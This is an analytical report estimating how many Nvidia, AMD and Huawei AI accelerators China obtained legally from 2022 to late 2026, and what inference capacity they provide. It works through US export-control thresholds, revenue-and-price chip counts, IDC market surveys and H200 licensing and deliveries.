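# Estimates of China's AI inference capacity from legally exported chips

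## The chips China could legally buy, and what is being counted

An AI accelerator is a processor, with fast memory mounted beside it, designed for the large matrix multiplications that make up most of a modern AI model's computation. Developers use accelerators for training, which sets a model's parameters from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. A country's inference capacity is how much inference the accelerators it can access are able to perform. It limits how many people can use a model at once and how long the model can work on each request.

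Nvidia and its American rival AMD dominate much of the world market for these chips, and Huawei, with its Ascend series, leads among Chinese designers. Since 2022 the US government has restricted what the two American firms may send to China, through the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The restriction was never total, and for most of the period some Nvidia or AMD chip was legal to ship because it fell below the thresholds in the rules or the Bureau had licensed it. Legally exported chips are easier to count than smuggled ones because their sellers publish accounts. But the accounts report revenue in dollars rather than the number of chips, and the Bureau's licence records are largely closed. According to the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a statute requires it to withhold certain licensing information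 unless releasing it is in the national interest.

### The legal windows

Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, without a licence until 26 August 2022, when the US government imposed a licence requirement on Nvidia directly. The Bureau issued its first general rule on AI chips later, on 7 October 2022. Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* reproduces the company's filing, in which the requirement covers both the A100 and the forthcoming H100 and takes effect immediately. Fortune (2022) put the sales at risk at up to $400 million. Because the requirement preceded the H100's release, Chinese companies could never buy that chip without a licence, so an H100 in a Chinese data centre does not normally belong in a count of compliant chips.

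The October 2022 rule restricted chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links between chips. The slower links mattered for training, where thousands of chips constantly exchange results, but each chip's arithmetic speed and memory were unchanged. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the US government blocked it.

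The block came with a revised rule, which the Bureau announced on 17 October 2023 and which took effect on 17 November. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Bureau dropped the test of chip-to-chip speed, which Nvidia had designed its China models around. The Bureau replaced it with a measure of performance per unit of chip area. Officials said the new measure would capture the A800 and H800, Export Compliance Daily reported.

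Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* on 9 November that samples of three replacement chips from Nvidia already existed and that mass production would begin within a month. The most powerful of the three was the H20, which Nvidia sold in China without a licence from early 2024 until April 2025. AMD's counterpart was the MI308X.

Even in those months, sales were subject to a separate rule that forbids exporting such chips for use in a Chinese "supercomputer". IFP calculated that a single site with more than about 2,700 H20s would qualify as one, and concluded that Tencent had probably passed that threshold already. An H20 that was otherwise legal to export could therefore be unlawful because of its actual use, and counts of compliant chips generally don't separate out such cases.

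On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia disclosed in a filing that the government's stated reason was the risk of use in a supercomputer. AMD (2025) determined that the requirement also applied to its MI308 products and warned of charges of up to about $800 million. In the quarter to 27 April, Nvidia (2025) sold $4.6 billion of H20s and took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

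The US government relented in mid-July 2025 and approved shipments of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, announced the H20 approval in Beijing, and AMD confirmed the MI308 approval the same day, according to Geopolitechs' *China’s Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*. Huang cautioned that rebuilding the supply chain would take time, since an AI supercomputer can take up to nine months to arrive after it is ordered.

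From this point, H20 sales also depended on the Chinese government, which did not let the chip in freely. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a study for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire argues that the refusal was almost certainly a bargaining move to obtain better chips, given how short of computing power Chinese firms were. He considers it possible but much less likely that Beijing misjudged how far domestic output lagged behind demand. A third explanation is industrial policy. *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) describes Beijing as having switched to encouraging the use of domestic designs. These explanations are compatible, and under any of them, a US licence after July 2025 is poor evidence that a chip arrived.

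President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200 to China, and on 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications for the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Approval requires an American laboratory with no stake in the deal to test samples from every shipment, and the exporter to certify that the sale will not delay any US order. Total exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States.

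Beijing's position then moved back and forth for months. Nvidia halted H200 production in early March while it waited for Chinese import approvals, and in mid-March Huang said the company had secured them, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). But in June he told shareholders that the H200 had not yet brought in any revenue from China and that he was unsure whether Beijing would let any of the chips in. In July a US official said deliveries had begun in very small numbers, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026).

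Nvidia then had one quarter of substantial sales to China, with $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products sold in the three months to 25 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The Hopper family includes both the H20 and the H200, so the $2.4 billion may not all be from H200s, though Caixin's headline describes the halt as one in H200 shipments.

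### Why a limit on arithmetic left room for the H20

The Bureau measures a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the definition. It starts from the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, doubles it because data sheets count each step as two operations, and multiplies by the bit length of the numbers involved:

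TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result is the one used. Multiplying by bit length puts different formats on one scale. For example, 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both give 4,800.

The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip needs a full licence for China if its TPP is 4,800 or above. A lighter procedure applies from 2,400 for all but the least dense chips, and the H20 is just over 1 per cent below that threshold.

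It also had to stay under a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic silicon in square millimetres. For a chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more, the lower tier also applies if the density is 3.2 or above. A chip with a TPP of 2,368 stays under 3.2 only if its silicon covers more than 740 square millimetres. Nvidia's Hopper die measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9. A large die with most of its arithmetic disabled therefore fit the rule better than a small, efficient one would have. Patel and colleagues wrote that the new chips were "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures.

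Neither measure includes memory. In December 2024 the Bureau began to control high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip, but only when it is shipped separately. The rule exempts memory in the same package as a logic chip whose main function is processing, and every accelerator contains such a chip. A Chinese firm could therefore still import an H20 with its HBM attached, though it could not import HBM on its own.

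IFP attributes the gap to timing. The government wrote the controls when the concern was training frontier models, which requires a lot of arithmetic, and inference looked secondary. By early 2025, developers were using inference to produce training data, run reinforcement learning and let models reason at length before answering. IFP proposed either removing the exemption for packaged memory or adding memory bandwidth to the thresholds. The April 2025 letter to Nvidia in effect added a bandwidth threshold, and the January 2026 rule includes one explicitly, allowing case-by-case review only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

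### Specifications, and the units that analysts use

The table gives nominal peak figures, without the doubling that makers advertise for sparse matrices (those in which many entries are zero). The last column shows each chip's 8-bit rate divided by the H100's.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 96 | 4.0 | 0.15 |
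| Nvidia H800 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| AMD MI308X | under 600 | 192 | 5.3 | under 0.3 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | about 640 | 64 | about 1.6 | 0.32 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 1,500 | 128 | 3.2 | 0.76 |

Some rows are more certain than others. McGuire says the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, which agrees with the table's ratio of 6.7. The H200's figures also fall under both limits in the January 2026 rule, which names the chip as an example. The MI308X's arithmetic entry is only an upper limit, inferred from the fact that the chip needed no full licence before April 2025. Its memory entries are those of the MI300X, the unrestricted AMD chip it is based on, assuming AMD cut only the arithmetic performance. Huawei has sold the 910B in several versions, so its row is approximate.

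An H100-equivalent (H100e) measures only peak 8-bit arithmetic performance. Analysts like it because it lets them add up different kinds of chips, and it is a fair first approximation for training. It can be badly misleading for inference, because inference runs in two stages that strain different parts of the chip.

The first stage is prefill, in which the chip reads the prompt. It processes all the prompt's tokens (words or fragments of words) together, so it uses each parameter it fetches from memory in many calculations, and arithmetic speed is the limit. In the second stage, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip must fetch the parameters again, along with the stored record of the conversation so far. It does comparatively little arithmetic with each byte, so memory bandwidth is the limit. Operators can use each fetch of the parameters for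 many users by answering them at once, which is one reason why estimating serving capacity from a chip count takes more than a single multiplication.

An H20 has 15 per cent of an H100's arithmetic throughput and 119 per cent of its memory bandwidth. Patel and colleagues called one of the new China chips over 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference, and IFP gives 20 per cent for the H20. That advantage nearly matches the H20's advantage in bandwidth, so it is best read as applying to decode. The H20 would be several times slower than the H100 on a long prompt with a short answer.

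The choice of unit can also reverse a comparison between American and Chinese chips. In H100-equivalents, 100,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs come to about 76,000 and 100,000 H20s to about 15,000, but the H20s have a quarter more total memory bandwidth. Nominal figures also overstate the 910C's performance. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that it performs 60 per cent as well as an H100, compared with the 76 per cent implied by the table.

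### Ordered, licensed, shipped, installed, used

News reports give figures for China's chips that differ by factors of three or more, and often the figures measure different things. IFP's account of the H200 in early 2026 includes several such figures. Chinese customers had ordered more than two million chips. Nvidia held about 700,000 in stock and had made about 250,000 more. The 50 per cent cap would have allowed exports of between 787,000 and one million. Nvidia had not yet earned any revenue from shipping the H200 to China.

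Orders measure demand, and buyers who fear a new restriction have reason to order early and to order more than they need. A change in the rules can also stop even a large order from being delivered. In April 2025 IFP counted 1.3 million H20s on order, worth over $16 billion, against roughly one million already in China, and within days the licence requirement had stopped the shipments. A figure for licensed chips is also only an upper limit, since the seller may never make them and the Chinese authorities may not let them in. The cap in the January 2026 rule is an even looser upper limit, because the Bureau may approve fewer chips under that policy than the cap allows.

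Company accounts reflect shipments, which are a flow, measured in chips per quarter. Installed stock is the sum of those shipments up to a given date, minus the chips that have failed or that their owners have retired. Inference capacity depends on the stock. The two are easy to confuse. Geopolitechs reported in July 2025 that most people in the Chinese industry put the number of H20s "being supplied" at 300,000 to 400,000, with some guesses as high as one million. Most of these guesses contradict IFP's estimate of the stock if "being supplied" meant all H20s delivered since 2024, but not if it meant the batch about to arrive.

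In the strict sense, a chip also counts as installed only once it is usable, which requires a server, a network, power and a building. A delivered chip can wait months for these. None of these figures include chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, although those chips process Chinese requests. A US rule of November 2026 restricts such rentals.

The last quantity is use, which is the hardest to observe from outside. Operators size their fleets for the busiest hour and keep some chips for training or experiments, so a country produces fewer tokens than its installed chips could. Utilisation, the share of capacity doing work at a given time, may be low because the country has chips to spare, because the organisations holding them cannot use them well, or because the chips are too hard to program. A chip count alone does not show which reason applies.

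## Counting chips from company revenue and prices, 2022 to April 2025

Nvidia has never published the number of H20s it sold, so analysts infer it from revenue and prices. The most detailed public estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. It essentially divides Nvidia's revenue from a chip by the chip's price, but Nvidia usually discloses neither figure.

### How the revenue model works

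Nvidia reports its Data Center division's sales every quarter, split into compute (mostly accelerators and the servers around them) and networking (the equipment that connects them). Epoch AI uses only the compute sales, which were $11.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023, $38.9 billion in the next and $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. The first figure is partly a guess, because Nvidia did not publish the split for 2022 and Epoch AI assumed that compute made up 75 per cent of the division's sales. The compute figures also include software and cloud services, but Epoch AI estimates that these make up no more than 5 per cent.

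Epoch AI then assigns the revenue to particular chips. Nvidia rarely breaks down its sales by model, so Epoch AI relies on what executives say when they present the quarterly results. For chips that Nvidia designed for China, Epoch AI can also estimate their share of revenue from China's share of sales. It assigns about 20 per cent of compute revenue to the A800 and H800 together until late 2023, when China accounted for 19 per cent of data-centre sales, and about 13 per cent to the H20 from February 2024 to April 2025.

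Prices come from the press and from analysts. Reuters reported in February 2024 that the H20 sold for $12,000 to $15,000 per card, and other reports from that year mostly fall in the same range. Epoch AI adopted a range of $10,000 to $15,000 for 2024 and $10,000 to $13,000 for 2025. The middle value it gives for each year is the geometric mean, the square root of the low price times the high one, which comes to about $12,200 for 2024 and $11,400 for 2025. The number of chips is then:

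chips = compute revenue × the chip's share ÷ average price

The published estimates also have 90% intervals. Epoch AI explains how it calculates them most fully for AMD, where it uses Monte Carlo simulation. A program draws a random value for each uncertain input from its range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results form the interval. Most of the intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database built with this method, run from about two-thirds of the median to about 1.5 times the median.

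### The H20 count

A reader can reproduce the central estimate for the H20 by hand. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so the year to January 2025 nearly matches the H20's first year on sale.

Year to January 2025: 13% × $102.3 billion = $13.3 billion, and $13.3 billion ÷ $12,200 = 1.09 million chips

Quarter to 27 April 2025: $4.6 billion ÷ $11,400 = 0.40 million chips

The sum is 1.49 million chips. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, published the total as 1,495,352 chips, or about 224,000 H100-equivalents, using Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI leaves its estimates unrounded so that they add up more accurately, and warns against treating them as precise.

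Most of the model's stated uncertainty is in the price. If every H20 sold for $10,000, the same $17.9 billion of revenue would correspond to 1.79 million H20s, or 268,000 H100e. At $15,000 each, it would be 1.19 million, or 178,000 H100e. The lower count is harder to defend because it requires a 2025 price above Epoch AI's range for that year. Capping the 2025 price at $13,000 raises the minimum to 1.24 million H20s.

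The $4.6 billion for H20 sales comes from Nvidia's own accounts, but the $13.3 billion is a less certain estimate. The Information reported that sales in China brought in $17 billion in the year to January 2025, or 13 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue, which also includes gaming cards and networking. Epoch AI applies that percentage to compute revenue alone, which works if China's share of accelerator sales was about the same as its share of Nvidia's other sales.

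The proxy can be checked directly for one quarter, the three months to 27 April 2025. Customers with a billing address in China or Hong Kong accounted for 12.5 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue (Nvidia, 2025), and the H20 accounted for 13.5 per cent of its compute revenue. The two percentages are close, so the proxy looks reasonable, but Chinese firms were stockpiling H20s at the time and the match may have been worse in a normal quarter.

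Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) now sorts revenue by where customers have their headquarters. By this measure, China accounted for $25.0 billion of the $130.5 billion in revenue for the year to January 2025, or 19 per cent. Applying that share to compute revenue would give 1.61 million H20s for that year alone. But customers with Chinese headquarters also spent $19.7 billion in the following year, when H20 sales to China were under $4.7 billion, so at least $15 billion must have gone on other products, which could include gaming cards, networking and chips for data centres abroad. If they had spent as much on other products a year earlier, only $10 billion would be left for the H20, or about 820,000 chips. They probably spent less on those products, given how fast Nvidia was growing. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.09 million falls between these two extremes, and the new figures give no strong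 reason to change it.

The model assigns China's entire share to the H20, a smaller bias that inflates the count if buyers also bought Nvidia's two other new China chips.

### The analysts' figure of one million

The widely reported figure of about a million H20s sold by Nvidia in 2024 began as a forecast, so it gives less independent support for the 1.09 million than it appears to. In July 2024 SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, predicted that Nvidia would ship over a million H20s to China that year for more than $12 billion, as TechNode (2024) reported. The forecast assumed a price of $12,000 to $13,000 per chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to make $12 billion selling AI GPUs to China*. By February 2025, publications such as Fortune (2025) were giving the same round numbers as an estimate of what Nvidia had actually shipped.

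Fortune compared the $12 billion with annual revenue of $60.9 billion, but Nvidia earned that in the year before the H20 went on sale. The $12 billion is just under 12 per cent of the correct year's compute revenue, close to Epoch AI's figure of 13 per cent. The agreement on the number of chips is less impressive, because Epoch AI cites the analysts' estimate among its evidence for the H20's price. The two calculations therefore share an input, and both could be wrong if the typical buyer paid much more or less than $12,000.

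### The older chips and AMD's

In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* combined Epoch AI's figures to count all the accelerators China had bought legally from foreign companies. The entries in its table are rounded.

| Chip | Number sold to China | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,400 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,200 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,400 |
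| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 223,700 |
| AMD MI250X | 3,000 | 600 |
| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 21,500 |

These add up to just under two million chips, or about 463,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). ChinaTalk gives a total of over 460,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000. The H20 makes up three-quarters of the chips but slightly less than half of the H100e. Measuring in H100e understates the H20's value for inference.

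ChinaTalk considers the A100 and MI250X entries the least certain. Nvidia sold the same A100 worldwide, so the accounts list no China-specific product, and any count for China relies on an estimate of its share of global sales. ChinaTalk presents the 198,000 A100s as purchases over the two years from the chip's release in 2020, but Epoch AI's Nvidia data begin in 2022, so sales from the first year and a half may be missing.

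ChinaTalk attributes most of the width of its interval to the A100. For that chip alone to raise the total to 570,000, China would need to have bought about 540,000 A100s, nearly three times the estimated number. The H20's price probably accounts for more of the width than ChinaTalk suggests. Changing the assumed price from $10,000 to $15,000 changes the total by about 90,000 H100e, which is more than the A100's entire contribution.

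The A800 and H800 are easier to attribute to China, since Nvidia made both for that market. At the middle of Epoch AI's price ranges, $10,000 to $15,000 for the A800 and $25,000 to $35,000 for the H800, the two entries represent about $4.9 billion of sales, or 20 per cent of roughly $25 billion. That total is plausible for a period that ended in late 2023, given that Nvidia's compute revenue for the full year to January 2024 was $38.9 billion.

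How that money was divided between the two chips is less clear, and the split affects the number of chips much more than their total computing power. A billion dollars bought about 82,000 A800s or 34,000 H800s, equivalent to 26,000 or 34,000 H100s respectively. There is also little evidence of H800 prices. Reuters reported servers with eight H800s priced at two million yuan, or about $280,000, while another article gave street prices of $35,000 to $69,000 per chip. Epoch AI considers the top of that range unrepresentative and uses its 2024 H100 price range with a slightly higher upper limit.

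The evidence for AMD's entry is weaker. AMD reports accelerator revenue together with server processor revenue, so Epoch AI has to estimate the accelerators' share before estimating any individual model's. It relies mainly on AMD's statement that accelerator revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024. Epoch AI notes that it is unclear whether AMD ever shipped the MI308X in high volume. But AMD expected the April 2025 restriction to cost it $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion in revenue that year. If the MI308X cost about as much as the MI300X, at $10,000 to $15,000, that revenue would equal 100,000 to 180,000 chips, so AMD was evidently planning to sell far more than the 32,500 in the tally.

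ChinaTalk's figures count each MI308X as 0.66 H100-equivalents (H100e), which looks too high. The chip could be exported without a licence before April 2025, which implies a ceiling of about 0.3 H100e. At that ceiling, 32,500 chips come to under 10,000 H100e. Using the ceiling instead of 0.66 would lower the overall total by at least 2.5 per cent.

### The 2025 order backlog

Chinese companies ordered far more H20s in early 2025 than they received. According to The Information, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others placed at least $16 billion in orders in the first three months of the year, before an expected US ban. IFP's figure of 1.3 million chips is that sum divided by a price of about $12,300 each. Nikkei Asia's sources, in an article KrASIA republished, said ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had asked for around one million H20s, ideally by the end of May. That was roughly a full year's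 supply, worth more than $12 billion. Both reports may be right, since The Information also counted orders from other buyers.

Nvidia's results show roughly how much of this arrived. On Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), for the quarter to 27 April 2025, Colette Kress, then chief financial officer, said all $4.6 billion of H20 revenue came before 9 April. She said the new controls had prevented a further $2.5 billion of shipments that quarter, and she expected them to cost Nvidia about $8 billion in the next. The three amounts total $15.1 billion, close to the reported backlog. The match could be partly luck, because the $8 billion may include orders that Nvidia expected but had not yet received.

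On these figures, Nvidia delivered at most about 30 per cent of the backlog, or some 400,000 chips. The true share is probably lower, since part of the $4.6 billion may have filled orders from 2024. Deliveries still rose to about 39,000 H20s a week between late January and 9 April, from an average of 21,000 a week over the previous year. Nikkei Asia's source also described the shipped portion as worth several billion dollars.

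The write-down is consistent with a large number of chips remaining undelivered. Nvidia first warned of a $5.5 billion charge (Fortune, 2025) but took $4.5 billion because it could reuse some materials. The charge reflects Nvidia's costs rather than its prices, and part of it covers commitments to buy components that had not yet become chips. Dividing $4.5 billion by the H20's selling price, which gives about 390,000 chips, is therefore not a useful estimate of how many were undelivered.

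*Nvidia orders 300000 H20 chips from TSMC due to robust China demand*, a July 2025 Reuters report carried in The Standard, gives a better estimate of Nvidia's leftover stock, at 600,000 to 700,000 H20s. At $11,400 each, the $10.5 billion of sales that Kress described as lost equals about 920,000 chips. So perhaps two-thirds to three-quarters of the undelivered chips already existed.

None of them belong in a count of China's stock for April 2025. Even IFP's figure of roughly one million H20s already in the country is close to the estimates for 2024 alone, so it seems to leave out most of the 400,000 that arrived in early 2025. Adding the full 1.3 million to Epoch AI's 1.5 million would be worse, because it would count the delivered chips twice and include about 900,000 that Nvidia had not shipped to these buyers before the ban. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia recorded no H20 sales to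 China in the following quarter.

### A check against Nvidia's own totals

Late in 2025 Jensen Huang disclosed that Nvidia had shipped four million Hopper chips and three million of its newer Blackwell chips outside China by October. (He gave the Blackwell figure as six million because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.) Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers, 8 per cent too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, 15 per cent too low. An error of the same size in either direction would put the H20 count between about 1.4 and 1.8 million.

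Huang also said that the four million Hopper chips had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each, but Epoch AI's division of revenue between chips attributes about $126 billion to them. At $25,000 each, that would be five million chips, a quarter too many. The model's estimate is closer to four million because it assumes higher prices. Epoch AI had raised its price ranges for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's disclosure, so the Hopper result is not a fully independent test of the model.

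Epoch AI offers several possible reasons for the extra $26 billion, including server components, sales of a cheaper data-centre chip that Epoch does not count separately, and rounding by Huang. Whatever the cause, the comparison supports the general approach of dividing revenue by price. It does not test the China share or the H20's price, because Huang's totals exclude China.

### Gaps between revenue and working chips

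Nvidia sells some accelerators inside complete servers, so its compute revenue includes other server parts. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, an eight-chip H100 server sells for about 38 per cent more than the chips alone. But most buyers get their servers from other manufacturers, and Epoch AI estimates that these other parts made up less than 10 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2023. If they had made up 10 per cent of H20 revenue, and reported prices were for bare chips, the count would fall to about 1.35 million. Distributors' margins can instead cause an undercount, because when a reported price includes a margin that Nvidia never receives, dividing Nvidia's revenue by that price gives too few chips.

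The 13 per cent share introduces another error because it is based on billing addresses, and Chinese companies can pay from elsewhere. In the year to January 2025, customers with Chinese headquarters spent about $8 billion more than customers with Chinese billing addresses. Some of that difference may have been billed to Singapore. According to KrASIA, Singapore accounted for 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue by billing address that year but less than 2 per cent by shipment.

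Nvidia stated that over 99 per cent of the controlled data-centre compute revenue billed to Singapore in early 2025 was for orders from US-based customers. That category covers chips above the full-licence threshold, such as the H100. The H20 was below the threshold, so the statement does not rule out Chinese firms having paid for H20s through Singapore. If these H20s had made up 5 per cent of Singapore's billings, the count for that year would be missing about 96,000 chips.

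Company accounts also cover only the first sale, so Nvidia's revenue doesn't reflect later resales or exports. Resales within China leave the national total unchanged, but chips that leave the country should be subtracted from it. Exports of used H20s are probably rare, since Kress said the chip had no market outside China. Nvidia did sell some of its leftover H20s elsewhere within months of the ban, according to Fortune, but those had never been in China and are not in the count.

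Finally, chips wear out, but ChinaTalk does not deduct burnt-out chips and Epoch AI does not model retirements. Epoch AI reasons that the world's stock is growing so fast that old chips are a small part of it. That argument is weaker for China's legally bought chips, because legal purchases nearly stopped in April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that a chip typically lasts three to six years. By the end of 2026 almost all of the A100s and A800s in the tally were at least three years old, and they account for 22 per cent of its H100-equivalents. If Chinese operators had retired half of them, the total would be about 50,000 H100e lower.

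## Counting chips from market surveys and deliveries, mid-2025 to late 2026

Dividing revenue by price yields very little after April 2025, because Nvidia's recorded sales of data-centre chips to China fell almost to zero and stayed there for more than a year. The evidence for this period comes mainly from market surveys of accelerator shipments in China and press reports about particular batches of chips. The surveys are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. IDC, a market research firm, counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, when Nvidia recorded almost no revenue from selling them there.

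### What IDC counted

Reuters saw a copy of IDC's report and made its figures public. Nvidia's 678,000 chips, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, gave it 34 per cent of the market, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei shipped 572,000 chips, up from just over 300,000, and had 28 per cent. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7 per cent, Cambricon 5 per cent, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 per cent and Hygon 3 per cent.

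AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investor's note on the same report, gives the total as 2.008 million chips, which is consistent with the two leading shares. Of these chips, 991,000 were GPUs, the type that Nvidia and AMD make, and 1.016 million were accelerators of other designs, such as Huawei's.

The named companies' shares add up to 81 per cent, which leaves about 380,000 chips. IDC tracks 11 Chinese suppliers and the press reports name only five, so the remainder includes chips from the other six, along with any from AMD. GPUs from makers other than Nvidia totalled 313,000, which is an upper limit for AMD. AMD's total is probably far lower, since several of the Chinese suppliers also make GPUs.

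For the whole of 2025, IDC counted about 1.65 million chips from Chinese suppliers, or 41 per cent of the market. That implies a total of about 4.0 million, with roughly 2.4 million from foreign suppliers.

Market surveys count each chip as one unit, however powerful it is. Research firms usually get figures from chipmakers, server makers and distributors, and estimate the rest. They may count a chip when its maker ships it or when a finished server reaches a customer, which can be months later.

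凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC did not specify which products make up Nvidia's 34 per cent, or whether they include the B200 and B300. US rules bar both of these Blackwell chips from China. AdValorem states that both are absent from the data, but its account is less reliable because it gives four Chinese companies 95 per cent of the non-GPU accelerators, or about 965,000 chips, when their reported market shares allow for at most about 925,000.

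The count is a poor guide to computing power unless the product mix is known. If all 678,000 chips were H20s, they would equal about 102,000 H100-equivalents; if all were H200s, they would equal 678,000. Total memory bandwidth would differ by only 20 per cent between the two cases. But if many of the chips are workstation cards, bandwidth would be well below both totals, because such cards normally use ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM.

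### What Nvidia recorded

The US government allowed H20 sales to China again in July 2025, but almost none followed. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to late October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call. At the 2025 price of $11,400 each, that is about 4,400 chips. Before the quarter, Nvidia had thought it could sell $2 billion to $5 billion worth.

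Kress said that "sizable purchase orders never materialized", which she blamed on geopolitical issues and growing competition in China (Motley Fool, *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). Nvidia's H20 sales to China for the year to January 2026 were under $4.7 billion, and $4.6 billion of that came before the April ban. The reopening therefore added fewer than 9,000 H20s by the end of that year, less than 1 per cent of the 1.5 million already sold.

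H200 revenue began only in mid-2026 and was larger. In the quarter Nvidia reported in August, H200 sales to China made up at most 1 per cent of data-centre revenue. Total revenue that quarter was $96.2 billion, so these sales were at most about $960 million.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the three months to late October, 2.2 per cent of its reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. Nvidia assumes no data-centre compute revenue from China in its outlook for the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

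Converting these sums into chip counts requires a price per chip, and there is little evidence for one. Huang's figures for Hopper sales outside China work out to $25,000 per chip. In the Chinese resale market, an eight-chip H200 server cost about two million yuan in late 2025, or roughly $35,000 per chip. That price includes the rest of the server and the reseller's margin, so it is probably higher than what Nvidia received. At these prices, $2.4 billion would buy between 69,000 and 96,000 H200s. The earlier quarter adds fewer than 40,000. Some of the $2.4 billion may have come from H20s, which would lower the H200 count.

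None of this helps explain IDC's figure for the first half of 2026, because the $2.4 billion quarter began in late July.

### The H200, from licence to rack

The US government approved far more chips than Nvidia sold. By May 2026, it had cleared 10 Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy the H200. A House committee later released records of the Commerce Department's approvals. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) puts these approvals at 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. That total includes AMD chips, so the number of H200s is lower by an unknown amount.

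Beijing's import approvals were the tighter constraint. In July 2026 The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission for limited numbers of H200s. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. The officials wanted the companies to use them for training and to favour Chinese processors for inference.

This preference complicates any estimate of inference capacity, because an H200 reserved for training serves no user requests. It can still add inference capacity indirectly if it takes over work from older chips, such as the H800, that the company then moves to inference.

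ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200 deliveries, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the power to run them. By early November, the stock there had reached about 600,000 H200s, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, carried by AsiaOne, 2026). One person said that several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s over the previous few months, and three said that small quantities had also come in through intermediaries and indirect routes.

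| Stage | Number of chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US approvals, December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,000, including AMD's | Committee records, via Crawford |
| Possible total of Beijing's permissions, July 2026 | under 200,000 | The Information, via AsiaOne |
| Stock in Hong Kong, early November 2026 | about 600,000 | Two unnamed sources, via AsiaOne |
| Nvidia's sales, late July to late October 2026 | 69,000 to 96,000 | $2.4 billion divided by an assumed price |
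| Deliveries to several internet companies | about 10,000 each | One unnamed source, via AsiaOne |

If "several" means three to five companies, they received 30,000 to 50,000 chips, about half of what Nvidia's revenue implies. If all 10 approved firms had received 10,000 each, the total would be 100,000, slightly more than the top of the revenue-based range. Nvidia may also have booked some sales when the chips reached Hong Kong. The evidence doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, but it suggests that tens of thousands of H200s, or at most slightly over 100,000, were delivered legally to the mainland.

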